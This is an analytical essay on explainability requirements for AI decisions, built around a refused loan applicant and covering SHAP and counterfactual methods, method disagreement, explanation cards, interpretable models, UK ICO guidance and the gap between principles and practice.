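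Maya Krishnan doubts that anyone needs the concept. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. They could often pursue those aims directly. The bank could test its model for discrimination by comparing approval rates for similar borrowers from different groups, and test its accuracy by checking the scores against whether past borrowers repaid their loans. Neither test requires anyone to understand the model, and Krishnan thinks people have overlooked solutions like these because they treat opacity as the problem.

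In a position paper, Afroogh and colleagues recommend something similar for complex models. They want experts to certify how well a system performs, in place of explanations produced after the fact, but they keep a role for technical research into how models work. One reason they give for certification is that the field has never agreed on whom explanations are for, what they should achieve or how to measure success.

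Krishnan's proposal works well for the developer and the regulator, whose questions are mostly about the model as a whole, but the applicant's question is about one refusal. A certificate that the bank's model gets 95% of its decisions right would not tell her whether its decision about her was wrong. Someone defending Krishnan could answer that the applicant's real aim is a correct decision, which a fresh review by a human would serve just as well. But the applicant would have to know what to tell the reviewer. If she does not know that the bank thinks she has three credit cards, she cannot point out that she has one. Krishnan does agree with the main argument that the first step is to establish what the explanation is supposed to achieve. If the aim is for a particular person to understand a particular decision, there may be no way to pursue it without an explanation.

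Scott Robbins also objects to the principle, arguing in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that a decision requires an explanation because of the harm it can do, whether or not AI makes it. A bank that refuses an applicant owes her an explanation whether a neural network or a branch manager made the decision. Most of a spam filter's decisions don't need one, and requiring it could stop people from using AI where it is useful and harmless.

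Robbins seems correct about the duty to explain, and his view also helps with the definition, because a particular decision usually implies an audience and a purpose. When a loan is refused, it is fairly obvious who the explanation is for. Liao and colleagues' finding that the type of application made no significant difference doesn't contradict this, because they deliberately chose five high-stakes applications, so their surveys included nothing like the spam filter. Robbins leaves out explanations that people want but aren't owed, such as one that would help a developer fix the spam filter.

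The "catch" in Robbins's title is less convincing. He argues that an explanation is useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, in which case they could write ordinary rules instead of training a model. But a bank can know that debt and income are acceptable grounds for refusing a loan, and that ethnicity is not, without knowing how much weight each acceptable ground deserves, so it trains a model to find the weights. An explanation could then reveal that the model was using an unacceptable ground or a proxy for one.

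### Six types of explanation in the UK guidance

The ICO and the Turing Institute have done more than most official bodies to break "explanation" into parts. Their guidance stems from an independent review of the UK's AI industry in October 2017, which recommended a framework for explaining AI decisions. They published the guidance in May 2020, according to SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), a notice for technology lawyers.

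The guidance has six types of explanation, and most of them come in two forms. Process-based explanations cover how an organisation designed and runs its system, while outcome-based explanations cover a particular decision. The ICO gives no loan example alongside the types, so the entries below are illustrations.

| Type | Process-based, for the bank's lending system | Outcome-based, for the refused applicant |
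|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the bank chose a neural network, and how it gets reasons out of it | Her card debt and short employment history counted most against her |
| Responsibility | Which supplier built the model, and which manager answers for it | Whom to contact for a human review, and how long it will take |
| Data | Which past loans the developers used for training, and how they checked them | The income, debts and credit file entries the bank used, and where it got them |
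| Fairness | How the bank tests for bias between groups of borrowers | Whether a similar applicant of another ethnicity would have had the same result |
| Safety and performance | How often the model was wrong in testing, and how the bank monitors it | Whether the system was working properly that day, and how uncertain her score was |
| Impact | What harm the bank thought refusals might do, and how it tries to limit it | What the refusal means for her, and what change would have led to approval |

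The responsibility row does not fit neatly into the two forms. The ICO says this type of explanation is strictly about process, but includes the arrangements for human review because people need them after a decision.

The list covers every answer the bank might have given its applicant at the outset and adds others, including one about fairness. It also makes a dispute between the bank and its supplier easier to resolve. If the contract had required an outcome-based rationale for each refused applicant, four unexplained SHAP scores would not have been enough.

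However, the types sort explanations by content, and an applicant may need several types for a single purpose. The ICO lists "challenging a decision" as a purpose of five of the six types. Under the sixth, impact, it mentions that knowing what would have changed the outcome might help someone challenge it. An applicant who wants to appeal could therefore use all six types. If she wants to know what to do differently, she will find part of the answer under rationale and part under impact.

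The ICO leaves the bank to choose which types of explanation to send her. It asks organisations to consider whether they are addressing their own staff, the people affected or auditors, as well as the setting and the effects of the decision, and says they may not need to supply every type. The ICO's *The principles to follow* states more generally that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach", which is consistent with the argument about audience and purpose. Data protection law restricts the bank's choice somewhat, mainly for fully automated decisions. Within those limits, a bank that preferred to write to applicants about its careful testing, and to say little about why it had refused them, could find support for much of its letter in the guidance.

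### The guidance in 2026

The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, as good practice rather than a statutory code. After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, a notice on the guidance said it was under review and might change. The ICO was still publishing it in July 2026.

The regulator must now write a text with more legal force, a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The requirement comes from regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026, according to *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, as will the regulator when it enforces the law. The firm expects the code in 2027.

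The ICO (2026) also consulted, from 31 March to 29 May, on new draft guidance about automated decisions that have significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform the code. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the draft tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms", so the regulator at least expects them to write for the people affected.

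The code had still not appeared in early November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it and reported that a new Information Commission had replaced the ICO. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ICO had earlier promised that the code would give "clear and practical guidance on transparency and explainability". If its drafters keep the six types, they will have to decide which ones a lender owes someone it has refused. Otherwise a court would have little in the code to judge the bank's letter against.

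## Accurate explanations and understandable explanations

Suppose a law requires the bank to tell refused applicants the main factors in the decision. A tester then knows the explanation's audience and purpose, and can check whether the bank's letter is faithful to the model and whether the applicant can understand it (its intelligibility).

A letter can pass one test and fail the other. A printout of the network's parameters is accurate but unreadable. "You owe too much on your credit cards" is easy to follow, but false if the network refused her mainly because of her short employment history. A letter can also pass both tests and be worthless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an explanation that only repeats the model's output. A letter saying "Your score was too low" would do this.

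Those letters are all bad. It is harder to know what to do when several good letters give different main factors, which can happen even with a model simple enough to calculate by hand.

### One formula with several main factors

Suppose the bank scores applicants with this formula:

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × balance

Income is yearly and balance is what the applicant has in her current account, both in thousands of dollars. The bank approves scores of 45 or more. The applicant has an income of 50 and a balance of 4, so she scores 25 + 8 = 33 and the bank refuses her.

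This model isn't a black box, but the bank still has to decide which input to name first, and it could use SHAP to do so. In a linear model, meaning a weighted sum like this one, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average in some reference group. If the group's average income is 70 and its average balance is 5, income contributes 0.5 × (50 − 70) = −10 and balance contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2. Together they explain why her score is 12 points below the group's average of 45, and her income is the main factor.

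If the bank instead uses a reference group with an average income of 52 and an average balance of 12, income contributes 0.5 × (50 − 52) = −1 and balance contributes 2 × (4 − 12) = −16. The applicant's balance is then the main factor, although neither the formula nor anything about her has changed.

Counterfactual explanations don't settle the matter. She needs 12 more points, and could get them by adding $6,000 to her balance or $24,000 to her income. The first is the smaller change in dollars, but it would raise her balance by 150%, while the second would raise her income by only 48%. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls this a key challenge for counterfactual methods, because the scales for different inputs rarely correspond in any meaningful way.

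The bank has at least two other options. It could compare the weights, which show how many points another thousand dollars would add, or compare how many of her 33 points came from each input.

| What the bank reports | Income | Balance | Named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (points per extra thousand) | 0.5 | 2 | Balance |
| Weight × her value (points she got) | 25 | 8 | Income |
| SHAP, reference group (70, 5) | −10 | −2 | Income |
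| SHAP, reference group (52, 12) | −1 | −16 | Balance |
| Counterfactual, balance only | no change | +6 | Balance |
| Counterfactual, income only | +24 | no change | Income |

Every row is a true statement about the same formula and the same applicant, so a court could not call a letter false whether it named income or balance. The rule would lead to a single answer only if it specified the method and the comparison group as well as "the main factors".

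SHAP's results also depend on how the software fills in missing inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice is often the most consequential one in methods of this type. The software can draw the missing values at random from the whole reference group, as in the table, or only from people who match the applicant on the inputs that aren't missing. The two approaches give the same results if the inputs are statistically independent, but usually give different results if they aren't.

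For example, suppose the bank also records which district the applicant lives in, though the formula ignores it. People in her district earn 60 on average, compared with 70 in the whole reference group, and balances are unrelated to district or income. With random filling, the district's SHAP value is zero. With matched filling, knowing only her district lowers her expected score by 5 points, but adding her district when her income is already known doesn't change it. SHAP averages these two effects, so the district gets −2.5, income gets −7.5 and balance gets −2. The district therefore ranks as the second most important factor in her refusal, even though the formula never used it. These values may fairly summarize which facts about her go with a low score, but they would badly mislead her about how the bank decided.

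### When explanation methods disagree

Data scientists often run into this problem at work. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 of them at three US companies in technology and financial services. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

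Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens by applying six methods to models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), and four based on gradients, which show how fast the output changes as each input changes. One dataset covered 1,000 German loan applicants. Another covered 4,937 criminal defendants whom COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending, had rated as high or low risk. The other two contained news text and photographs.

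For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 14 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. In these cases, features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on the loan data, perhaps because it has 20 features and the defendants' data has only 7. It was stronger still on text, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, though, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions of the image in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

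These figures do not show that most of the explanations were false. Applied to the two-input formula, a plain gradient method would report the weights, in the first row of the table. Another of the six, "gradient times input", would report the second row. The two methods give different main factors for the formula, and Krishna and colleagues found that they consistently disagreed on real data too. Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods conflict, "Which is correct?" is usually the wrong question, because each depends on assumptions that someone has to choose. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

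In practice people choose between methods on other grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people five pairs of explanations, chosen because they disagreed strongly. Participants who thought a pair disagreed could say which explanation they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was an option they picked it 67% of the time, compared with 7% for gradient times input. About a third of their reasons were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition is worrying because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal when a model is doing something unexpected.

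Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of participants resolved such conflicts with ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve them. That figure is based on only the 14 people who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear answer, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Measuring faithfulness would be the natural solution, but researchers have found it difficult. Katakam (2026) points out in *AGOP-IxG* that nobody knows the true attribution on real data, meaning how much each input contributed to the model's output, so people typically choose methods by convention. Katakam built artificial datasets for which the true attribution could be calculated and ranked five methods on them. On two real datasets, one of them about credit card default, the methods performed similarly and none was best throughout.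 *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares metrics meant to identify the most faithful explanation and finds that they disagree with each other.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), a follow-up to the work by Krishna and colleagues, proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it more often. A bank that did this would have fewer conflicts to resolve, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Counterfactuals are no more consistent than attributions. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) examined 92,000 explanations and found "alarmingly high" disagreement between methods, enough to let a provider include or leave out whichever features it preferred.

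### What a faithful explanation can leave open

People usually read an explanation of one decision to learn about other cases. The applicant wants to know what would happen if she earned more, or whether the bank would also refuse her neighbour. Günther and colleagues worked out mathematically when an explanation supports any such conclusion. They assumed that the software computes every explanation perfectly, so their results hold even for error-free explanations.

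They start by representing what the recipient already knows about the model as a set of possible models, such as all weighted sums or all decision trees. When the applicant learns her score, she can rule out every model that would have given her a different one. The explanation then lets her rule out every remaining model that would have come with a different explanation.

An explanation is informative, in their sense, if this last step also rules out some combination of scores for other people. The test involves a hypothetical random sample of other applicants. The models still possible after she learned her score could produce various combinations of scores for that sample. The explanation is informative if there is any chance of drawing a sample for which it makes one of those combinations impossible.

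SHAP values for the two-input formula give the applicant enough information to work out anyone's score, if she knows that the model is a weighted sum and that the reference averages are 70 for income and 5 for balance. Her income is 20 below average and contributed −10, so its weight must be 0.5. Her balance is 1 below average and contributed −2, so its weight must be 2.

If an applicant knows only that the model is a decision tree, of any depth, she can conclude nothing from her SHAP values about how it treats other people. Those values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for people, real or hypothetical, who share at least one exact input value with her. A deep enough tree can isolate each of a thousand other applicants in a tiny region of the input space and give them any score without changing her SHAP values. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative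 for trees of unlimited depth, even with any finite number of explanations. SHAP becomes informative if the applicant knows a limit on the tree's depth.

How much a counterfactual tells the applicant depends on whether the bank has found the nearest approved point. If it has, she knows that the bank would refuse everyone closer to her than that point, which is informative however complex the model is. But software usually searches by trial and error and cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest point. Without that guarantee, she knows only the outcome for one hypothetical person, and a complex model could give almost identical people different decisions. Neither counterfactual in the table is the nearest point, at least if distance is measured in a straight line in dollars. Adding about $1,400 to her income and $5,600 to her balance would reach a slightly closer approved point.

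The result is less damaging in practice than it may sound, because it concerns what an applicant can rule out with certainty, and a bank's real model is unlikely to put a thousand people in separate compartments. Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to future work, and they accept that explanations can be useful for debugging. They also studied only tabular data, which is what most lenders use.

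"Informative" is also a low standard. The earlier tree with 4,096 end points is only 12 questions deep, so SHAP is informative about it for anyone who knows that depth limit. But the proof of this works by using up all the end points, which takes a sample of thousands of applicants, and no borrower could use that. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

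### Three assumptions about a counterfactual

Many of the same researchers later applied this result to lending in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026). They imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, the same figures as in the two-input example, but the bank's model is different. The bank refuses her and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She expects her income to rise to $55,000, which would let her save $5,000 a year and reach the target at 34. Her plan is sensible, but it relies on things the bank has not told her.

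She assumes monotonicity, meaning that going further in the suggested direction will not undo the approval. If $14,000 is enough, $16,000 should be too. She also assumes that the counterfactual is stable, meaning that it will still work if her other details change a little. By the time she reapplies, she will be two years older and earning more. She may also assume stability around the input, meaning that the same advice would work for people similar to her. She would rely on this if she gave the advice to a friend, or if the bank assessed her using slightly outdated details.

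The two-input formula is monotonic because both weights are positive. But it fails both kinds of stability if the bank suggests the smallest change that works. Raising her balance to 10 gives the applicant the 45 points she needs, but if her income has meanwhile fallen from 50 to 49, she gets 44.5 and the bank refuses her again. A friend who earned 49 from the start would also be refused with a balance of 10. The bank could prevent this by suggesting a balance of 12, which would give the applicant 49 points and let her qualify even if her income fell by 8.

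With a complex model, the bank cannot read the safety margin off a formula, and even monotonicity may not hold. Günther and colleagues show this with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained to predict whether people have high incomes. According to its counterfactual, working longer hours would lead to a favourable prediction, but working even longer than that made the prediction unfavourable again. The counterfactual was formally correct, but the person who received it could not tell how fragile it was.

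### Explanation cards

As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an explanation card to each explanation. To make one, the provider checks how the model behaves near the applicant and near the counterfactual, then states in plain language which conclusions she can and can't safely draw.

Their example comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card tells an applicant that the bank refused her because she has no savings, and advises her to open a savings account with at least 100 Deutschmarks. It says this will work as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in her number of dependents could alter the result. The card adds that the bank refuses similar applicants under 26.5 years old for the same reason and gives them the same advice.

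The card explicitly addresses each of the three assumptions. It also shows that opening a checking account can lead the model to refuse someone a loan, which is odd. An applicant or a regulator might want to ask about this, but would not have known to ask from the counterfactual alone.

For a decision tree, the provider can work out these limits exactly. Each question on the path to an approval bounds one input, and together the bounds describe everyone who reaches that end point. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a stable region is informative, even if the model could be any continuous function. The region may be very small, but the card shows its size.

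SHAP cards are more technical. Günther and colleagues designed one for a doctor using a model to predict heart disease. A chart of patients' SHAP values for age may slope upwards, as if a higher age meant a higher predicted risk. But changing age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, and in one of their examples, making the patient older lowered the predicted risk. The card adds two lines to the chart, showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age varies among similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the slope as the effect of age.

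Nobody has yet shown that the cards work for their intended users. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so it is unknown whether applicants would misread the condition about checking accounts or skip it. Their loan card also comes from a single decision tree, which they chose partly because its limits are easy to extract. A large neural network has no decision path to follow, and they give no loan card for one. A card also stops being valid once the bank retrains its model. Günther and colleagues think cards could help organisations comply with parts of the EU AI Act, but that also depends partly on whether people understand them.

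### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that banks, courts and hospitals should use models that people can read, so that the model is its own explanation, instead of trying to repair explanations of black boxes.

Her main argument is that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because if it matched the model perfectly, the bank could discard the model and use the explanation. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the applicant can't tell whether her case is among the 10% where it is wrong. This is a strong objection to methods like LIME that put a simpler model in place of the original. It is less convincing against explanations in general, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The SHAP values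 in the table, for example, are exactly correct for the formula even though they don't reproduce it.

Rudin also points out that a second model can match the first one's outputs while using different inputs. ProPublica, a US news organisation, included race in a simple model of COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may have used only age, criminal history and similar facts, which correlate with race in the data. The SHAP value for the applicant's district is misleading for the same reason. A readable model would avoid this mistake, because anyone could see whether it used race or district.

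Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data organised into meaningful columns, as loan records usually are. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to predict credit defaults with a black box and then explain it. Readable models predicted defaults just as well, and one by a team that included Rudin won a prize. Rudin also cites a list of three rules that predicted reoffending in one Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

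Results from other researchers also support Rudin's claim. On the German loan data used by Krishna and colleagues, who were not testing that claim, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) was right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for a random forest and 70% for a neural network. The test set had only 200 applicants, so the difference between the top two is about two people. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares readable models with large models pre-trained for tabular data and, as its title indicates, attributes high reported accuracy to inputs that gave away the answer, not to the type of model.

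The same work tested the faithfulness of KernelSHAP and LIME on a readable model whose true ranking of factors was known. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, KernelSHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used, and its top ten shared only about six factors with the true top ten. Some of that gap may come from LIME measuring something slightly different, but a bank with a readable model could have reported the true ranking instead of estimating it.

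Rudin suspects that readable models do so well because a limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. But according to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), accurate models of different types differ in which features matter. The reasons the applicant gets may therefore depend on which of several equally good models the bank happened to choose.

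None of this proves that a readable model will always be accurate enough. The loan datasets are small and tidy, and a lender that uses raw transaction records might gain more accuracy from a complex model. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but she is speaking from her own experience, mainly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She also concedes that building a good readable model can take a lot of expertise and computing time.

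Another reply is that a model can be of a readable type and still be too large for anyone to read, like the tree with 4,096 end points. Rudin's answer is to make size part of the training objective. The software looks for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × size

where λ (lambda) is how much accuracy the bank would give up to make the model one unit smaller. If λ is 0.01, each end point has to improve accuracy by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The large tree would get a penalty of 40.96, while the share of wrong answers can never exceed 1, so the software would never choose it. Finding the best small model is a hard computational problem, though Rudin's group has solved it for some datasets in under a minute. She also accepts that a large set of rules can give short explanations of single decisions, which is true of the large tree.

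Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule is much easier to check than a duty to be "explainable", because an auditor only has to compare two accuracy figures.

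Neither rule would determine which main factor the bank should name. The two-input formula is as readable as a model can be, and it still gave six answers, split evenly between income and balance. The bank could avoid the choice by printing such a short formula in the letter. With a readable model of 40 inputs, it would probably have to summarise, and someone would have to choose the method and the comparison group.

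## How an undefined principle stalls before it becomes a requirement

Before anyone at the bank chooses an explanation method or a comparison group, someone has to turn a principle into a task. Suppose the board adopts the OECD's AI principles. The compliance department condenses the explainability principle into a policy that "Customers must be able to understand our credit decisions." A product manager then condenses that into a task for the software team, "Add explanations to refusals." The wording gets shorter at each step but no more specific, so the developer who picks up the task still has to decide almost everything.

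### What the OECD sentence leaves open

The OECD text calls for information about the data sources, factors, processes "and/or" logic that led to an output, so that the people affected can understand the output. The table compares this wording with two ways a developer might apply it to the refused loan.

| Choice | OECD wording | A quick reading | A thorough reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which output | "prediction, content, recommendation or decision" | The applicant's score | The refusal, including the cut-off the bank chose |
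| Which audience | "those affected by an AI system" | Refused applicants who ask | Everyone the model scores, including people approved at a higher interest rate |
| What form | "plain and easy-to-understand information" | A standard paragraph on where the bank gets its data | Her main factors, and what would have changed the result |
| How accurate | Only "consistent with the state of art" | Whatever the explanation software returns | Factors that someone has tested against the model |
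| When delivered | Nothing | Within a few weeks of a request | In the refusal letter |
| Who checks | Nothing | The developer | Someone outside the team who has access to the model |

The words "and/or" alone let the developer supply any one or more of the four kinds of information, which allows 15 versions (2⁴ − 1). The standard paragraph would be hard to defend, because people must also be able to challenge the output. But the principle doesn't specify who hears the challenge or who decides when an explanation is "feasible and useful", so presumably the bank decides.

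The quick version might take an afternoon, while the thorough one could take months and involves decisions that a developer has no authority to make, such as whether to tell customers the cut-off. Vague laws put developers in a similar position. According to TechNews' *歐美 AI 監管死線逼近* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, ambiguous new AI rules have forced developers to in effect interpret the law, turning abstract duties into instructions a chatbot can follow.

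Researchers call the distance between such texts and working software the principles-to-practices gap. It causes at least four problems for explainability: nobody can verify compliance, the organisation that has to explain can choose the easiest interpretation, duties are left unassigned among the companies in a supply chain, and teams in the same company build to different interpretations.

### Nobody can verify compliance

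An auditor with only the OECD text could not fail either version in the table. Even a bank that explained nothing might pass by arguing that explanations weren't feasible.

Better access to the system helps less than one might expect. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what an outside examiner could establish with two levels of access. An examiner who can only query the system can enter invented applicants and compare each decision with its explanation. For example, if the bank's letter gives card debt as the reason, she can lower the debt and see whether the score rises. An examiner who also has the source code and training data can check that the developers set up the explanation software sensibly.

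Neither examiner can show that a letter giving debt as the reason is correct and one giving income is wrong, because a complicated black box has no single true reason to compare them with. Using breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues compared the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy to those of the same type of model trained on random labels, and found them hard to tell apart. Someone who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second model had learned nothing useful.

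They conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This approach, like Krishnan's similar proposal, suits a regulator better than an applicant asking about one refusal.

Checking whether an explanation is "plain and easy-to-understand" is also difficult. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind and generally found them hard to understand. One protested, "but I am a lawyer". These comments come from only three interviews, though a questionnaire gave the same result. If these experts struggle, a bank can't assume that its compliance staff can judge the software's explanations.

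Companies report similar trouble. Drawing on early findings from Daimler Truck, *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) attributes hard-to-test requirements to disagreement about what explainability should provide and for whom. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study of people who work on language software, also found no consensus on definitions. Those interviewed named evaluating the quality of explanations as a key challenge.

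### The bank can choose the easiest reading

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings for explanations. In a cooperative setting, such as a developer debugging a model, everyone wants the most useful explanation. In an adversarial setting, the parties have opposing interests. An applicant refused a loan might use the explanation to contest the decision, so the bank has an interest in giving her one that reveals no grounds for doing so. Bordt and colleagues argue that most research on explanation methods implicitly assumes a cooperative setting, while most legal discussion concerns adversarial ones.

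Bordt and colleagues tested a common type of black-box model on German credit data with 20 features and found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank could report whichever was least awkward without lying.

An organization could also influence the explanation through its choice of model. On one dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for a typical person from one model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision about that person. On another dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could give different SHAP explanations even where they agreed. An examiner would struggle to object to either model, since both were about equally accurate.

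In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) describe how an explanation could hide discrimination. A mortgage lender turns an applicant down because of her gender but tells her that she would have got the loan with a much higher income or more collateral. The statement may be true, but she never learns that her gender played a part.

*From What to How* also defines three kinds of malpractice, using terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, one of its authors. Applied to the bank, they would look something like this:

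- **Ethics shopping** means choosing among principles to justify what an organisation already does. The bank might go through the official definitions of explainability until it found one that its existing network met.
- **Ethics bluewashing** means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures in order to look more ethical. The bank might advertise "explainable lending" on the strength of SHAP scores that nobody had checked.
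- **Ethics shirking** means doing less ethical work where it seems to bring less return. The bank might write careful letters in countries with active regulators and send a form letter everywhere else.

Writers often call all three "ethics washing". A vague principle makes them easier because nobody can point to a requirement that the bank has failed to meet.

These examples show what a lender could do, but the evidence of what companies actually do is less direct. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, based on surveys and interviews with 59 AI builders with expertise in transparency, reports low motivation and few incentives to provide transparency. Newman, discussing the 2020 study of 20 organisations for Brookings, suggests that engineers who found faults in their models may not have had enough incentive to share them. Both fit the idea that companies choose easy readings,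 but neither shows a company deliberately choosing a misleading explanation.

The bank's interests also partly overlap with the applicant's. It makes money by lending, so it gains if she learns how to qualify and comes back. That gives it a reason to offer good advice on what to change, but no reason to reveal a mistake or a discriminatory rule. Bordt and colleagues add that an explainer has more reason to be honest when the two sides will deal with each other repeatedly, because the other side would eventually stop trusting it if it gave false explanations. The bank may lack that incentive, since it may never deal with the applicant again after refusing her.

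They suggested that models people can read may be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting. The earlier example gives some reason for doubt, because even with a two-input formula, the bank could truthfully name either income or balance as the main factor.

### Duties fall between companies

The OECD principle applies to "AI Actors", a term broad enough to cover a bank, the company that supplied its model and possibly the company that sold it data. Each can reasonably assume that another will do the explaining.

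Laws often specify who must explain a decision, but that organisation may not have the evidence to do so. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot and Ana Jankov give the example of a lender that declines an application because of an AI-assisted credit score. The decision may depend on several models and data sources, other software, the lender's own rules and the judgement of its staff, and these parts often belong to different companies. They point out that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that shaped a particular result.

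Suppose the bank rents its scoring model from a supplier and refuses the applicant in spring. She complains in autumn, after the supplier has updated the model. The bank resubmits her application and gets a different score. It can run SHAP on the new model, but that explains only the new score, and the new model might have approved her. Without a record of the version used in spring, neither company can reconstruct the refusal, even if both want to help.

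Cools (2025), in *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, found a case of this kind at the BBC, the British public broadcaster. He interviewed 22 staff in late 2023 and ran a workshop with six participants. They described a tool from a large technology company that did not want to disclose how the tool worked, and the BBC's lawyers had to help find a workaround. A contract can require disclosure and record-keeping, but only if the buyer knows what to ask for and the supplier agrees.

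*Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), a review of the research literature, lists four common barriers to responsible AI: modularity and the supply chain, the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and organisational culture.

### Teams in the same company build to different meanings

The BBC's written principles already covered transparency and explainability. Cools found that departments shared broad goals but applied these ideas differently to the systems that recommend programmes.

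Editorial staff wanted recommendations to respect the BBC's journalistic standards. One of them described a system that had suggested a light-hearted programme about liposuction after a serious documentary on eating disorders. Data scientists wanted to understand and improve their algorithms. Designers thought about what the audience would see, such as a "Why you're seeing this" label. The legal department wanted documentation it could check against data protection law. Senior managers tended to think about reputation and liability.

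An explanation that satisfied one of these groups could fail another. A list of the viewing habits that led the system to recommend the liposuction programme might tell a data scientist what had happened, but an editor would want to know why nothing had stopped the recommendation. Staff also disagreed about who was responsible for explainability. Some named the editorial policy team, some named a group called Responsible AI, and others named the legal department.

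To manage these differences, the BBC's technical teams met regularly with editors and kept "decision logs". One respondent said that needing approval from several departments forced staff to be open about their decisions. A designer had worked out four levels of disclosure, ranging from basic information to raw data for specialists. People can therefore manage different readings of a principle if they discover them early enough, though this takes time.

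Recommending a programme is also much less serious than refusing a loan, and Cools studied only one organisation. At the bank, the modelling team might run SHAP to look for faults, the legal team might file a description of the model, and customer services might write a friendlier letter. All three could report that they had made the system explainable, but the applicant might still not know why the bank refused her.

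### Comparing AI with medicine

Many professions work with vague principles, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compares AI with medicine, whose four classic principles closely resemble those in many AI documents. A principle such as respect for a patient's autonomy is no more precise than explainability. Mittelstadt argues that medicine can use such principles because it has four things that AI development lacks:

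1. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to put the patient's interests first. Developers at private companies answer mainly to the company and its shareholders.
2. Medicine has a long professional history that has produced detailed norms of good conduct. AI developers come from many disciplines and work on very different products.
3. Medicine has proven ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees, professional boards and policies based on difficult past cases.
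4. Doctors who fall short can lose their licence or face a malpractice claim. Most software developers need no licence.

Without these, Mittelstadt argues, agreement on principles can hide serious disagreement. He calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", which people can reasonably interpret in conflicting ways. The conflict appears only when someone, usually a developer, tries to apply them. A company gives up nothing by signing a code with no enforceable duties, and may improve its reputation straight away.

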